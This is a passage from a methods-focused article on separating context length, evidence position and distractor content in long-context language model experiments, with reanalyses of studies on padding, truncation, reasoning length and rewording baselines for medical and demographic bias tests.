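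The loss can therefore occur without an increase in the distance to the question, although such an increase may add to it. Du and colleagues go further and conclude that length itself is decisive, because performance fell even with the evidence in the two most favorable places, the beginning and the end. But as the prompt gets longer, each layout moves the evidence farther from one end. If distance from the start and distance to the question both reduce performance, both layouts will show a loss even when $\lambda$ is zero.

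The padding is another confound. Whitespace did far more harm than neutral text in Liu's comparison of paddings, so whitespace itself may have caused part of the loss here. Mistral's longest prompts also nearly filled its 32,000-token window. Du and colleagues didn't test any commercial model with the whitespace before the evidence. Using neutral text would rule out an effect specific to whitespace, but the evidence would still move from the start of the prompt to 30,000 tokens in.

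### A factorial design with 3,200 prompts

Testing many positions at every length gives more information than choosing one. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, crossed five factors in a set of artificial questions:

- four context lengths, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens
- ten relative depths, at the middle of each tenth of the context
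- four levels of distractor, from none to passages that conflict with the evidence
- four types of reasoning, such as comparing two facts or doing arithmetic
- five random seeds, each of which generates a different version of the question

This gives 4 × 10 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 3,200 prompts, or 640 combinations with five prompts each. Every length has the same mix of depths, distractors and reasoning types, so these factors can't explain a difference in average results between two lengths.

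Five prompts are far too few to judge a single combination, such as arithmetic with conflicting passages at one depth and one length. If each answer is scored right or wrong and the true accuracy is 60 percent, the standard error is about 22 points for one combination, 5.5 points for the 80 prompts at one depth and length, and 1.7 points for the 800 prompts at one length. Five right answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 48 percent. If all 640 combinations had a true accuracy of 60 percent, chance would still produce about 50 perfect scores and 6 or 7 scores of zero, so a researcher looking for weak spots would find apparent ones even if none existed.

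Xia's score is the share of the evidence's possible benefit that the model gets. A score of 0 means the model does no better than without the evidence, and 1 means it does as well as with the evidence alone. The averages follow a regular pattern, and the table compares the results with a simple prediction that the model can use evidence within about 4,800 tokens of the end of the context and nothing earlier.

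| Context length | Depths within 4,800 tokens of the end | Predicted score | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.791 |
| 8,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.599 | 0.618 | 0.543 |
| 16,000 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| 32,000 | 1, and 1 on the boundary | 0.15 | 0.163 | 0.150 | 0.157 |

At 32,000 tokens, the models scored 0.75 to 1.00 at the last depth, 0.43 to 0.50 at the depth on the boundary and at most 0.11 at any earlier depth. These scores are close to what we would expect if software had cut every prompt to roughly its last 4,800 tokens. Xia set the context window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented such a cut, at least for the shorter prompts. The published averages can't show whether one occurred, but it would be a surprising coincidence if models from two families had the same natural limit.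 Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the model received would show whether the prompts were cut.

These results don't establish an effect of length separate from distance, with or without a cut. At a fixed relative depth, the distance to the end of the context grows in proportion to length, and here that distance alone predicts most of the decline. The boundary of the usable context stays at nearly the same distance in tokens, although grouping results by relative depth makes the usable part appear to shrink from the whole context to 15% of it.

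### When padding moves the point of measurement

Position can also affect the analysis done after the model has run. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measured how strongly the neurons of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model respond to elements of the Python language, such as the word "for" at the start of a loop. Because a neuron's usual activity depends on where in the prompt it is measured, Wilam divided each response by the neuron's usual spread for the same type of token in the same fifth of the prompt.

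A check on 31 language elements added padding before the element to see whether prompt length changed the readings. Eight types of statement appeared sensitive to length, with more than 5 percent of their neurons flagged. But in 54 to 98 percent of their prompts, the padding had moved the point of measurement into a later fifth, where responses were divided by a different ordinary spread. A response of 3 units is 3 spreads where the ordinary spread is 1 but only 2 where it is 1.5, so the reading can change even if the neuron's activity hasn't.

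When Wilam used the baseline from the unpadded prompt throughout, the index of length sensitivity fell by a median of 26 percent across the eight statements. Two statements dropped below the 5 percent threshold and six stayed above it, including "for" loops, where the share of flagged neurons fell from 49 to 31 percent. The correction held position constant only in the calculation. The statement's position in the prompt still varied, so the remaining sensitivity could come from either length or position. Wilam measured neurons rather than the model's answers, but the same error can occur with answers if a researcher compares each score with a baseline for its part of the prompt and the padding moves the evidence into another part.

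### Choosing, crossing and reporting positions

The following procedure makes clear which position effects a length experiment includes:

1. Choose the measure of position that matters for the claim. For a fact that a user mentions at the start of a long conversation, keep the absolute place fixed and let the distance grow. For a question about the latest message, keep the distance fixed and let the earlier text grow. For a search through documents in no particular order, use many relative depths.
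2. Cross the other measures with length if the budget allows. Otherwise, assign depths at random, with equal numbers in each part of the prompt at every length, and use the same questions at every length.
3. Record $b$, $e$, $g$ and $q$ for every prompt, in the model's own tokens, and check that the model received the whole prompt.
4. Report the results for each combination of length and depth, with the distances in tokens as well as percentages, and include positions away from both ends.

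When there is only one piece of evidence, the simplest crossed design varies the padding before and after it independently. These invented figures are the percentages of correct answers to the question about the meeting room:

| Padding before the evidence | No padding after it | 4,000 tokens after it | 8,000 tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94% | 90% | 86% |
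| 8,000 tokens | 92% | 88% | 84% |

Across each row, the evidence stays at the same absolute position, and the score falls 4 points for every 4,000 tokens added after it. Down each column, the distance from the evidence to the question stays the same, and the score falls 2 points for every 4,000 tokens added before the evidence. Three of the prompts each have 8,000 tokens of padding in total, so their scores of 88, 90 and 92 percent show the effect of position at a single length.

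The experimenter can then say that 8,000 more tokens reduced accuracy by 4 to 8 points, depending on where they were added. The average over the three placements is 6 points, but it applies only to an equal mix of them. If most users of a service ask about something they wrote long ago, their loss will be closer to 8 points.

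## Finding which content matters by replacing and removing text

Suppose the model names the wrong room after 4,000 tokens of old office e-mail. The experimenter has already measured the effects of length and position, but still doesn't know which e-mails caused the error. To find out, the experimenter can replace some of them with other text of the same length, or delete them. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the experimenter can also keep part of that reasoning fixed and change only the prompt before it. This tests whether the added text affects the end of the answer directly or only through what the model wrote earlier.

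### Replacing text at equal length

Replacement keeps the length of the prompt and the position of the evidence, and changes only the text around the evidence. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) uses a prompt with one passage that contains the answer and the 19 other passages that a search program ranked highest for the question. The comparison condition swaps those 19 for low-ranked passages of nearly the same length. If length or the number of passages caused the whole loss in performance, the swap would make no difference.

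Liu applied the same idea to finding the river's secret code. One condition surrounded the evidence with neutral filler, and the other put competing statements in the same positions. These statements had the same wording as the evidence, except that each used one of 51 nouns and its own number. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 100 percent of the questions correctly among neutral filler and 11 to 21 percent among the competing statements.

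Because the nouns were random, some of the competing statements were rivals that gave the river a different code. By chance, some of the shorter prompts contained no rivals, so they can be compared with prompts that did. The loss in this table is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct code's probability fell from its value in the short prompt. A loss of 1 means the probability fell to 37 percent of that value, and a loss of 2 means 14 percent.

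| Model, prompts of up to 2,048 tokens | Mean loss with no rival | Mean loss with at least one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.175 | 1.812 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 2.238 | 112 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.022 | 1.381 | 63 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.058 | 2.796 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.344 | 3.239 | 9 |

Liu's summary says that a single rival multiplies the loss by 9 to 110. But the ratios compare no rivals with at least one, and prompts of 2,048 tokens had about three on average. The results by exact number come from Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens:

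| Rivals | Loss | Probability of the correct code, relative to the short prompt | If the model split its probability evenly among the stated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.37 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 2.48 | 8% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.71 | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 3.26 | 4% | 17% |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | 3% | 14% or less |

The last column matters because nothing in the prompt marks which code is right. If one sentence gives 4821 as the river's code and another gives 7306, a careful reader would have to guess too. The measured probabilities are lower than an even split would give, but guessing could still explain them, because averaging logarithms heavily penalizes confident wrong guesses. A model that always put 93 percent on one of two codes, and chose the wrong one half the time, would have an average loss of 1.37, which is what Liu measured with one rival.

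The experiment shows that contradictions hurt performance far more than neutral text of the same length. It doesn't show how much of this effect comes from failing to find the evidence and how much comes from guessing that no model could avoid. A better test would give the model a reason to prefer one of the contradictory statements. For example, an older e-mail could say the meeting is in room 310, and a newer one could say "The meeting has moved to room 214."

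Statements that shared only the wording of the evidence did little harm when Liu inserted up to five of them about other nouns. The number inserted explained at most 0.3 percent of the variance in the loss. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* reports a different result with 300 records in about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated, but only 88.9 percent when they all had the same format as the evidence and described other people. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from 2.8 to 22.2 percentage points.

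These figures are consistent with 4 errors in 36 prompts. If that is the sample, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence. GPT-4.1 fell by only 3.3 points. The effect of hundreds of statements that share only the format is still unknown, because Liu's prompts of 4,096 tokens or more all contained at least one rival.

Real documents seldom contradict the evidence so plainly. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled 128,000-token prompts with a varying mix of less distracting filler and passages that were related to the question but lacked the answer. Accuracy fell steeply over the first tenth of related passages and slowly after that. In one set of questions, the first tenth caused 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss of accuracy. *MUDDLE* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind in gpt-5-mini. On-topic documents lowered its performance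 more than random documents of the same length, which barely changed it. The size of the effect depended on the model.

Because of the steep start, replacement tests can understate how much a passage matters. In the Qwen2.5-7B example, replacing nine tenths of the related passages in a prompt full of them would recover only 42 percent of the loss. An experimenter who replaced them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered, because the others would keep accuracy low. Adding one related passage to a prompt of neutral filler would show its effect much more clearly. It is therefore worth both adding the suspected text to a clean prompt and replacing it in the full one.

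### Why attention predicts the loss but may not cause it

If competing statements do harm by drawing attention away from the evidence, the attention left on the evidence should predict the loss. To test this, Liu selected the eight attention heads in each model that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, then measured the average share of attention they gave the evidence just before the answer. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent.

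This shows only that attention predicts the loss, because Liu measured both in the same run and never changed attention independently. A rival statement could draw attention away from the evidence and also make the wrong code more probable in some other way. Attention would then predict the loss even if restoring it did not reduce the loss. Among prompts with no rival, where losses were small, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance, so much of its predictive power seems to come from separating prompts with rivals from prompts without them.

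The comparison with length also depends on the range of conditions. The main analysis covered a fourfold range of lengths, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, while the content ranged from random words to outright contradictions. Almost any measure of content would beat length here. The advantage persisted on two models between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, at about 32 percent for content against 2 or 3 percent for length, but those tests also covered only a fourfold range of lengths and had the same strong contrast in content.

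A causal test has to change attention without changing the text. Gao and colleagues tried this by lowering the temperature of the attention softmax, which should concentrate attention on the highest-scoring text, but accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors. This result doesn't refute the attention explanation, because the change probably disturbed computations the model had learned at the normal temperature.

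*The Intrusion Pathway* describes a more selective intervention. At the position where the model predicts the next token, the researchers blocked about ten attention heads, roughly 1 percent of the total, from attending to the context. This recovered 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks, which is causal evidence that distractors reduce accuracy partly through those heads. But the researchers chose the heads by a different criterion from Liu's, so the result doesn't validate Liu's measure.

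### Harm from text that gives no rival answer

Most of the experiments in *The Intrusion Pathway* use added text that contains no competing answer. In one example, a model completes "The capital of Germany is" after different opening sentences. The table shows how each opening sentence changed the score of "Berlin" before the softmax.

| Text before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
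|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |

In this example, a sentence about computers did almost as much harm as a false statement about Germany, and a statement in the format of the answer helped. Liu found almost no harm from irrelevant text and severe harm from rivals. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The model learned Germany's capital in training, so the sentence about Paris shows it what kind of answer to give. In Liu's task, the river's code appears only in the prompt, and a statement about another noun's code doesn't help the model find it.

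The outcome measures differ too. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a drop in the correct token's score doesn't change its probability if its competitors' scores fall equally. With short irrelevant prefixes, the correct token's score in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competitor fell by only 0.28. In Qwen2.5-7B, both the score and the lead rose. Irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens had a more consistent effect, reducing the lead in all five models by 0.73 to 1.26.

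These comparisons use the bare question as the baseline, so they combine the effect of irrelevant content with the effect of adding any text. For the heads that seemed to contribute to the harm, the researchers also compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of exactly the same length. In that comparison, the heads still promoted words from the irrelevant text, but much of the drop in their support for the correct answer disappeared. This suggests that part of the apparent content effect comes from putting any text before the question.

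### Random text as a control for worked examples

A few-shot prompt gives the model several solved examples before the question. It is much longer than a prompt without examples, so length confounds any comparison between the two. Ovcharov (2026) examined this in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, using 12 open models to sort 204 Ukrainian news items into seven topics.

The study measures how far the examples move the model's internal state, the list of numbers that represents its processing at the point where it answers. If $h_0$ is the state without examples and $h_1$ is the state with them, the shift is

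$$\text{shift} = 1 - \cos(h_0, h_1)$$

The shift is 0 when the two states point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. Ovcharov then replaced the examples with random text of the same length, measured the shift again and subtracted this second shift from the first. The remainder is supposed to be the effect of the examples' content.

Dividing the random-text shift by the total shift in Ovcharov's table gives 11 to 79 percent across the 12 models, with a median of about 22. Only three models exceed 40 percent: Llama 3.3 70B at 79, DeepSeek R1 14B at 61 and Mistral 7B at 45. The table therefore doesn't support Ovcharov's statement that length alone accounts for 40 to 79 percent of the shift.

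The main conclusion is also too strong. Ovcharov argues that a larger total shift seems to mean more harm, and that subtracting the random-text shift as a control reverses this relationship. But in the published figures for the ten models with usable answers, the total shift already has a positive rank correlation of about 0.41 with the benefit from examples. Subtracting the random-text shift raises the correlation to 0.65, and with ten models that increase could be chance.

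The study's main example of a model harmed by examples is Llama 3.3 70B. Adding examples lowered its accuracy from 58.3 to 55.9 percent, a loss of 5 questions out of 204, which isn't statistically significant. Blocking the model's attention to the examples raised accuracy to 59.3 percent, 7 more correct answers than when it could attend to them. Ovcharov treats this as causal confirmation, but the differences are very small. Masking the examples also leaves a gap in the position numbers, which can affect accuracy by itself.

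The subtraction also has a problem, because the shift measures how far Llama's state moves but not in which direction. Random text and real examples could move it by similar amounts in unrelated directions, so a 79 percent ratio doesn't mean that 79 percent of the examples' effect comes from length.

Ovcharov acknowledges that random text also differs from examples in more than meaning, since it has different word frequencies, less predictable sequences and no sentence structure. A model may react to any of these differences. Replacements that keep more of the original would narrow down the cause. Shuffling the words of the examples keeps their vocabulary but destroys the sentences, and attaching wrong topics to real news items keeps everything except the correct pairing. If accuracy stayed the same with the wrong topics, the examples would probably be helping by showing the format rather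 than by teaching the task.

### Deleting text without deleting the evidence

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a prompt or model to see whether an effect remains. Deleting text from a prompt changes the prompt's length as well as its content, and moves everything that follows. The worst error is to delete the evidence by accident and attribute the result to the shorter prompt.

In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) measured how much this error matters. One of the tests, BABILong, has questions about simple facts, such as who went to which room, scattered through prose from old books. Arjmandi shortened the same 240 prompts to a quarter of their length in two ways. Naive truncation cut out the middle, whatever it contained. Distractor-aware truncation kept every sentence that stated a fact and shortened the prose between them.

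| Model | Accuracy with the full prompt | Change after cutting out the middle | Change after shortening only the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | −13.8 points | +8.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | −43.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | −61.3 | +1.7 |

Cutting out the middle left all the facts in place in only 0.8 percent of the prompts, so the naive results don't show that shorter contexts themselves harm models or that the strongest models depend most on long ones. The strongest models lost the most because they had been answering the most questions correctly. When the shortened prompts kept the facts, none of the four models did worse, and the gains for Haiku and Sonnet were statistically significant.

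The 0.8 percent figure overstates how often the answer was missing, since a question doesn't need every fact in the prompt. GPT-5.5 still answered 31 percent correctly after the naive cut, though some of these answers may have been guesses. A quarter of the prompts contained no prose, so distractor-aware truncation couldn't shorten them, and the two methods therefore don't always produce prompts of equal length.

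Shortening the prose also moves the facts closer to one another and to the question, so the gains for Haiku and Sonnet could come from a shorter prompt, less distraction or shorter distances. Replacing the deleted prose with neutral filler would restore the length and most of the distances. If accuracy stayed at its improved level, the content of the deleted prose probably caused the original loss.

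Experimenters can sometimes check by computer that a deletion preserves the answer. In another of Arjmandi's tests, the model must find which points in a network a path of limited length can reach. For all 550 questions in the data set, Arjmandi recomputed the answer from the shortened list of connections and got the original answer every time. The evidence is harder to define in ordinary language. In a test where the model must return one particular reply from a long conversation, deleting other turns while keeping the matching requests and replies still lowered Sonnet's score by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted turns contained context that this definition of the evidence missed.

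Deletion can also show that seemingly harmless text lowers accuracy. Gao and colleagues started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens and shortened them in two series. In the first, they began with 80 percent related passages and 20 percent random ones, and removed only related passages. In the second, they began with the opposite mixture and removed only random passages. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both series until the prompts reached 47,000 tokens.

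In the second series, about 26,000 tokens of related passages remained throughout, so the improvement must have come from removing random text. This suggests that added text can do harm even when it doesn't compete with the evidence, at least for the two models tested, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. But the deletions also reduced the number of passages and the typical distance from the evidence to the question, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. The results of the two series diverged only at 27,000 tokens, when the first had almost no related passages left and did better.

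### Holding the partial answer fixed

When a model reasons before it answers, added text can change an early stage of the reasoning, which can then affect everything after it. Holding a partial answer fixed separates this indirect effect from the prompt's direct effect on later stages, whereas comparing final answers does not.

Rodionov and colleagues used this method to study why irrelevant context makes reasoning shorter. The largest reduction was 74 percent, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA Diamond after one unrelated exchange earlier in the conversation. The largest reduction with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the question was about 66 percent, for gpt-oss-120b. The subject of the added text seemed to matter little. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b averaged 24,180 reasoning tokens without added text, 11,876 after Shakespeare, and 11,055 after a collection of mathematical lemmas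 and proofs.

The added text mostly shortened the reasoning that came after the model first stated an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after 797 tokens on average without added text and after 698 with it. The reasoning after that point fell 36 percent, from 2,624 tokens to 1,677. Either the added text changed the reasoning before the answer so that it seemed to need less checking, or it made the model more likely to stop regardless of what it had already written.

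If $r$ is a fixed piece of partial reasoning, the direct effect on stopping is

$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{added text}, r) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{no added text}, r)$$

When Qwen3-32B rewrote the last 64 tokens of reasoning from irrelevant context, this difference was 25 points (46 percent with 16,000 added tokens and 21 percent without them). With the added text, the model was also less likely to use words that often introduce a check. "Wait" appeared in 5 percent of the continuations instead of 11 percent, and "but" in 20 percent instead of 46 percent.

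Where the researchers cut the reasoning may exaggerate the effect, however. They made each cut 64 tokens before the point where the model had stopped in irrelevant context. Some of these cuts will fall where that particular context happened to make stopping likely, so the model is more likely to stop again when it continues in the same context. Reasoning written without added text has the opposite bias. The researchers tested both kinds of reasoning on two other models, and the table shows how often each model finished within the 64 tokens.

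| Model and source of the partial reasoning | Continued without added text | Continued after long irrelevant text | Continued after an unrelated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, written without added text | 12.2% | 14.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, written after long text | 3.1% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, written without added text | 35.0% | 35.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, written after long text | 16.1% | 16.1% | 32.9% |

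For Qwen3.5-27B, the long text raised the stopping rate by 7.9 points when the reasoning came from the long-text condition but by only 2.6 when it came from the condition without added text. The bias would produce this pattern, and with about 500 problems, the 2.6-point increase could be due to chance. For Gemma, the long text had almost no effect on stopping, although it had shortened Gemma's reasoning on the same problems by 36 percent. The unrelated exchange had a much clearer direct effect, raising Gemma's stopping rate by 22 points even in reasoning written without it, where the bias works against such a result.

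The last 64 tokens are only part of the process, though. In another test, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Gemma had finished with the Shakespeare text in its prompt and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." The average length was 8,058 tokens with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt and 10,301 with it removed. The irrelevant text therefore directly affected how long Gemma kept checking.

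Irrelevant text has a similar direct effect on confidence. The researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning halfway through, to avoid choosing a place where the model was about to stop, and asked it to rate its confidence in the partial solution. For reasoning written without added text, the model gave the highest rating 38 percent of the time under the original prompt and 58 percent with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front. For reasoning written after irrelevant text, the figures were 17 and 37 percent. Higher confidence could be why the model checks less, but the experiment didn't change confidence separately to test this.

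The partial answers should be text that the model wrote. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling, where the experimenter selects among continuations that the model produced. Moving the model's own reasoning to a different prompt is a milder intervention, but the model might still have been unlikely to write it in response to that prompt. An experimenter can reduce this problem by collecting partial answers under every condition, cutting them at several set fractions of their length, and continuing each one many times under every prompt.

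## Testing whether an edit does more than a rewording

Replacing a passage can show that the new text changed a model's answers, but not that its meaning did, because every edit also changes the wording. Yang and colleagues tested this on 919 diagnosis questions for which the patient's gender was irrelevant. When they swapped every gendered term, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, it changed 14.1 percent (p = 0.27 for the difference), so the first result does not by itself show gender bias.

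A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4 percent after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase (p = 0.04). Gender may have had some effect of its own, but paraphrasing alone produced about four fifths as many changes as the gender swap.

### Building a rewording baseline

A rewording baseline is the change in output caused by a paraphrase that alters as many tokens as the edit under test. Matching the number of tokens matters because heavier paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions about 100 patients after paraphrases that changed between 5 and 60 percent of the tokens. As more tokens changed, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 percent on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5 to 13 percent on whether the patient needed a visit. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavy paraphrase could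 therefore hide a real effect, while a full rewrite could appear to have an effect only because it was compared with a light paraphrase.

The method has four steps:

1. Make the edit, count the tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original until it has changed the same share of tokens. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. If it failed, they generally kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target.
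3. Run the tested model on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase. Measure how far the edit and the paraphrase each move the output from the original's.
4. For each item, subtract the paraphrase's divergence from the edit's, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

### Measuring the change in an answer

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the model's answer changes. It misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85.

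Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the probabilities themselves. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after the edit, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when the model switches from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. In the example, $P$ is (0.95, 0.05), $Q$ is (0.85, 0.15) and $M$ is (0.90, 0.10). The first sum is 0.024 and the second is 0.018, so the divergence is 0.021. A fall in the first answer's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 would flip the model's answer, but the divergence would be only 0.007.

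Suppose a paraphrase of the same item moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.88, a divergence of 0.012. The edit's divergence is then 0.009 larger than the paraphrase's on this item. A paired t-test can be used to check whether the average excess over all items is larger than chance would produce.

The flip rate has only one value for the whole data set, so Yang and colleagues tested it by resampling the items 1,000 times and counting how often the edit's flip rate no longer exceeded the rewording's. In their simulations, Jensen–Shannon divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

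### Reanalysing MedPerturb

The main reanalysis concerns *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical advice. It reported that changes to a patient's gender or writing style swayed models more than clinicians. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or made the language more colorful ("wow", "really"). The models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

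Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this experiment on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models and added a rewording baseline. They tested four edits on three questions with each model, using five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 involved the colorful edit on the smaller model, and they covered 2 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Neither gender edit had a significantly larger effect than rewording on any question.

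The researchers also compared each edit with a weaker control, repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, and 14 of the 24 combinations exceeded this sampling noise. Twelve of those 14 did not significantly exceed the rewording baseline. The change of baseline may not explain all twelve, because the two comparisons also used different statistics. The sampling-noise comparison used ten sampled answers per prompt, while the rewording comparison used next-token probabilities for two of its five measures and the majority vote of three sampled answers for the other three.

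The one positive result is also less secure than the rest, because matching works poorly for large edits. For the gender edits, 98 percent of the paraphrases met the target. Only 22 percent did for edits that changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, and nearly all of those edits were changes of style. One colorful rewrite of a 58-token message made 222 token changes, while the closest paraphrase made 142. When a paraphrase changes too little, the edit it is compared with looks stronger than it is. But half of the colorful edits had a paraphrase that reached at least 97 percent of the target, so the mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the result.

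The reanalysis undermines the claim that the models were responding to gender in particular. It doesn't refute the comparison with clinicians, because they never saw the paraphrases. Models could still be more sensitive than people to rewording of every kind.

The closest thing to a reply is *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group that doesn't cite the reanalysis. It compared five models with ten physicians and again concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and tone. Because an edit might have changed the medical facts, the study repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points.

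This check addresses changes of meaning, but without a paraphrase condition it can't separate the effects of gender and tone from the effect of rewording. Some of the results look like a general reaction to rewriting. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy at judging whether a patient needed a visit fell from 82.8 percent on the original texts to between 59.0 and 61.8 percent after each of the four edits. Removing a patient's gender and adding hedges to the symptoms have little in common except that a language model rewrote the text. The tone edits covered only two of the four data sets, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the two gender edits alone gave 59.6 and 59.5 percent.

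### Positive and negative checks

A method that rarely finds an effect may just be insensitive. Researchers can test the method by applying it to a change that should have an effect (a positive check) and to one that should not (a negative check).

For the positive check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed 87 percent of its answers and the larger one 96 percent, far above the rewording baseline. For the negative check, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures did not significantly exceed the baseline, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

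Passing the positive check is easy, so it is weak evidence that an experiment can detect small effects. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a more informative version in a study of demographic bias, by planting artificial disparities of four sizes in their data and checking whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19. Its estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, but their confidence intervals included zero, so the study could not reliably detect disparities that small.

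### Testing for a consistent direction

Flip rates and divergences measure the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a gender swap lowers the log-odds of treatment by 1 for every patient, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 for half of the patients and lowers them by 1 for the other half. The changes are equally large, but only the gender swap puts a group at a disadvantage.

A regression can test for such a pattern. Yang and colleagues applied one to Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, using 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Two Qwen3 models chose between the two professions for each person. The regression was

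$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. The direction $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. A negative $\beta$ means the model is less likely to call the same person a professor when the biography describes a woman. The sample has equal numbers of men and women, so any shift the swap causes equally in both directions cancels out.

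The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. A shift of −0.5 multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. Yet the swap flipped the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, because the models usually gave one answer such a high probability that a shift of half a unit of log-odds rarely changed it.

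The same distinction limits the reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues compared 14 demographic profiles with a white, 60-year-old man in 70 scenarios. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favorable decision by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent. But none of the 14 profiles changed the output significantly more than a paraphrase did.

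But these tests didn't account for the direction of the shifts. A shift that averages 1.00 across 70 scenarios must be fairly consistent or very large in some of them, while the effects of paraphrases may largely cancel out. The researchers left out the regression because each profile had a single reference and no opposite. They could still have subtracted the paraphrase's signed shift from the profile's in each scenario and tested the average. Without that test, the result doesn't rule out a consistent preference for some groups.

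Their reanalysis of Q-Pain, a test of racial bias in pain treatment, has a different weakness. With GPT-2 Large, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and in 4 of those 5 the matching paraphrase also had a significant effect. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference, because two effects can both be significant even when one is much larger. A separate regression tested this difference for Black and Asian patients against white patients, and found no significant bias beyond the effect of the paraphrase in any of three models.

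### Where the method can go wrong

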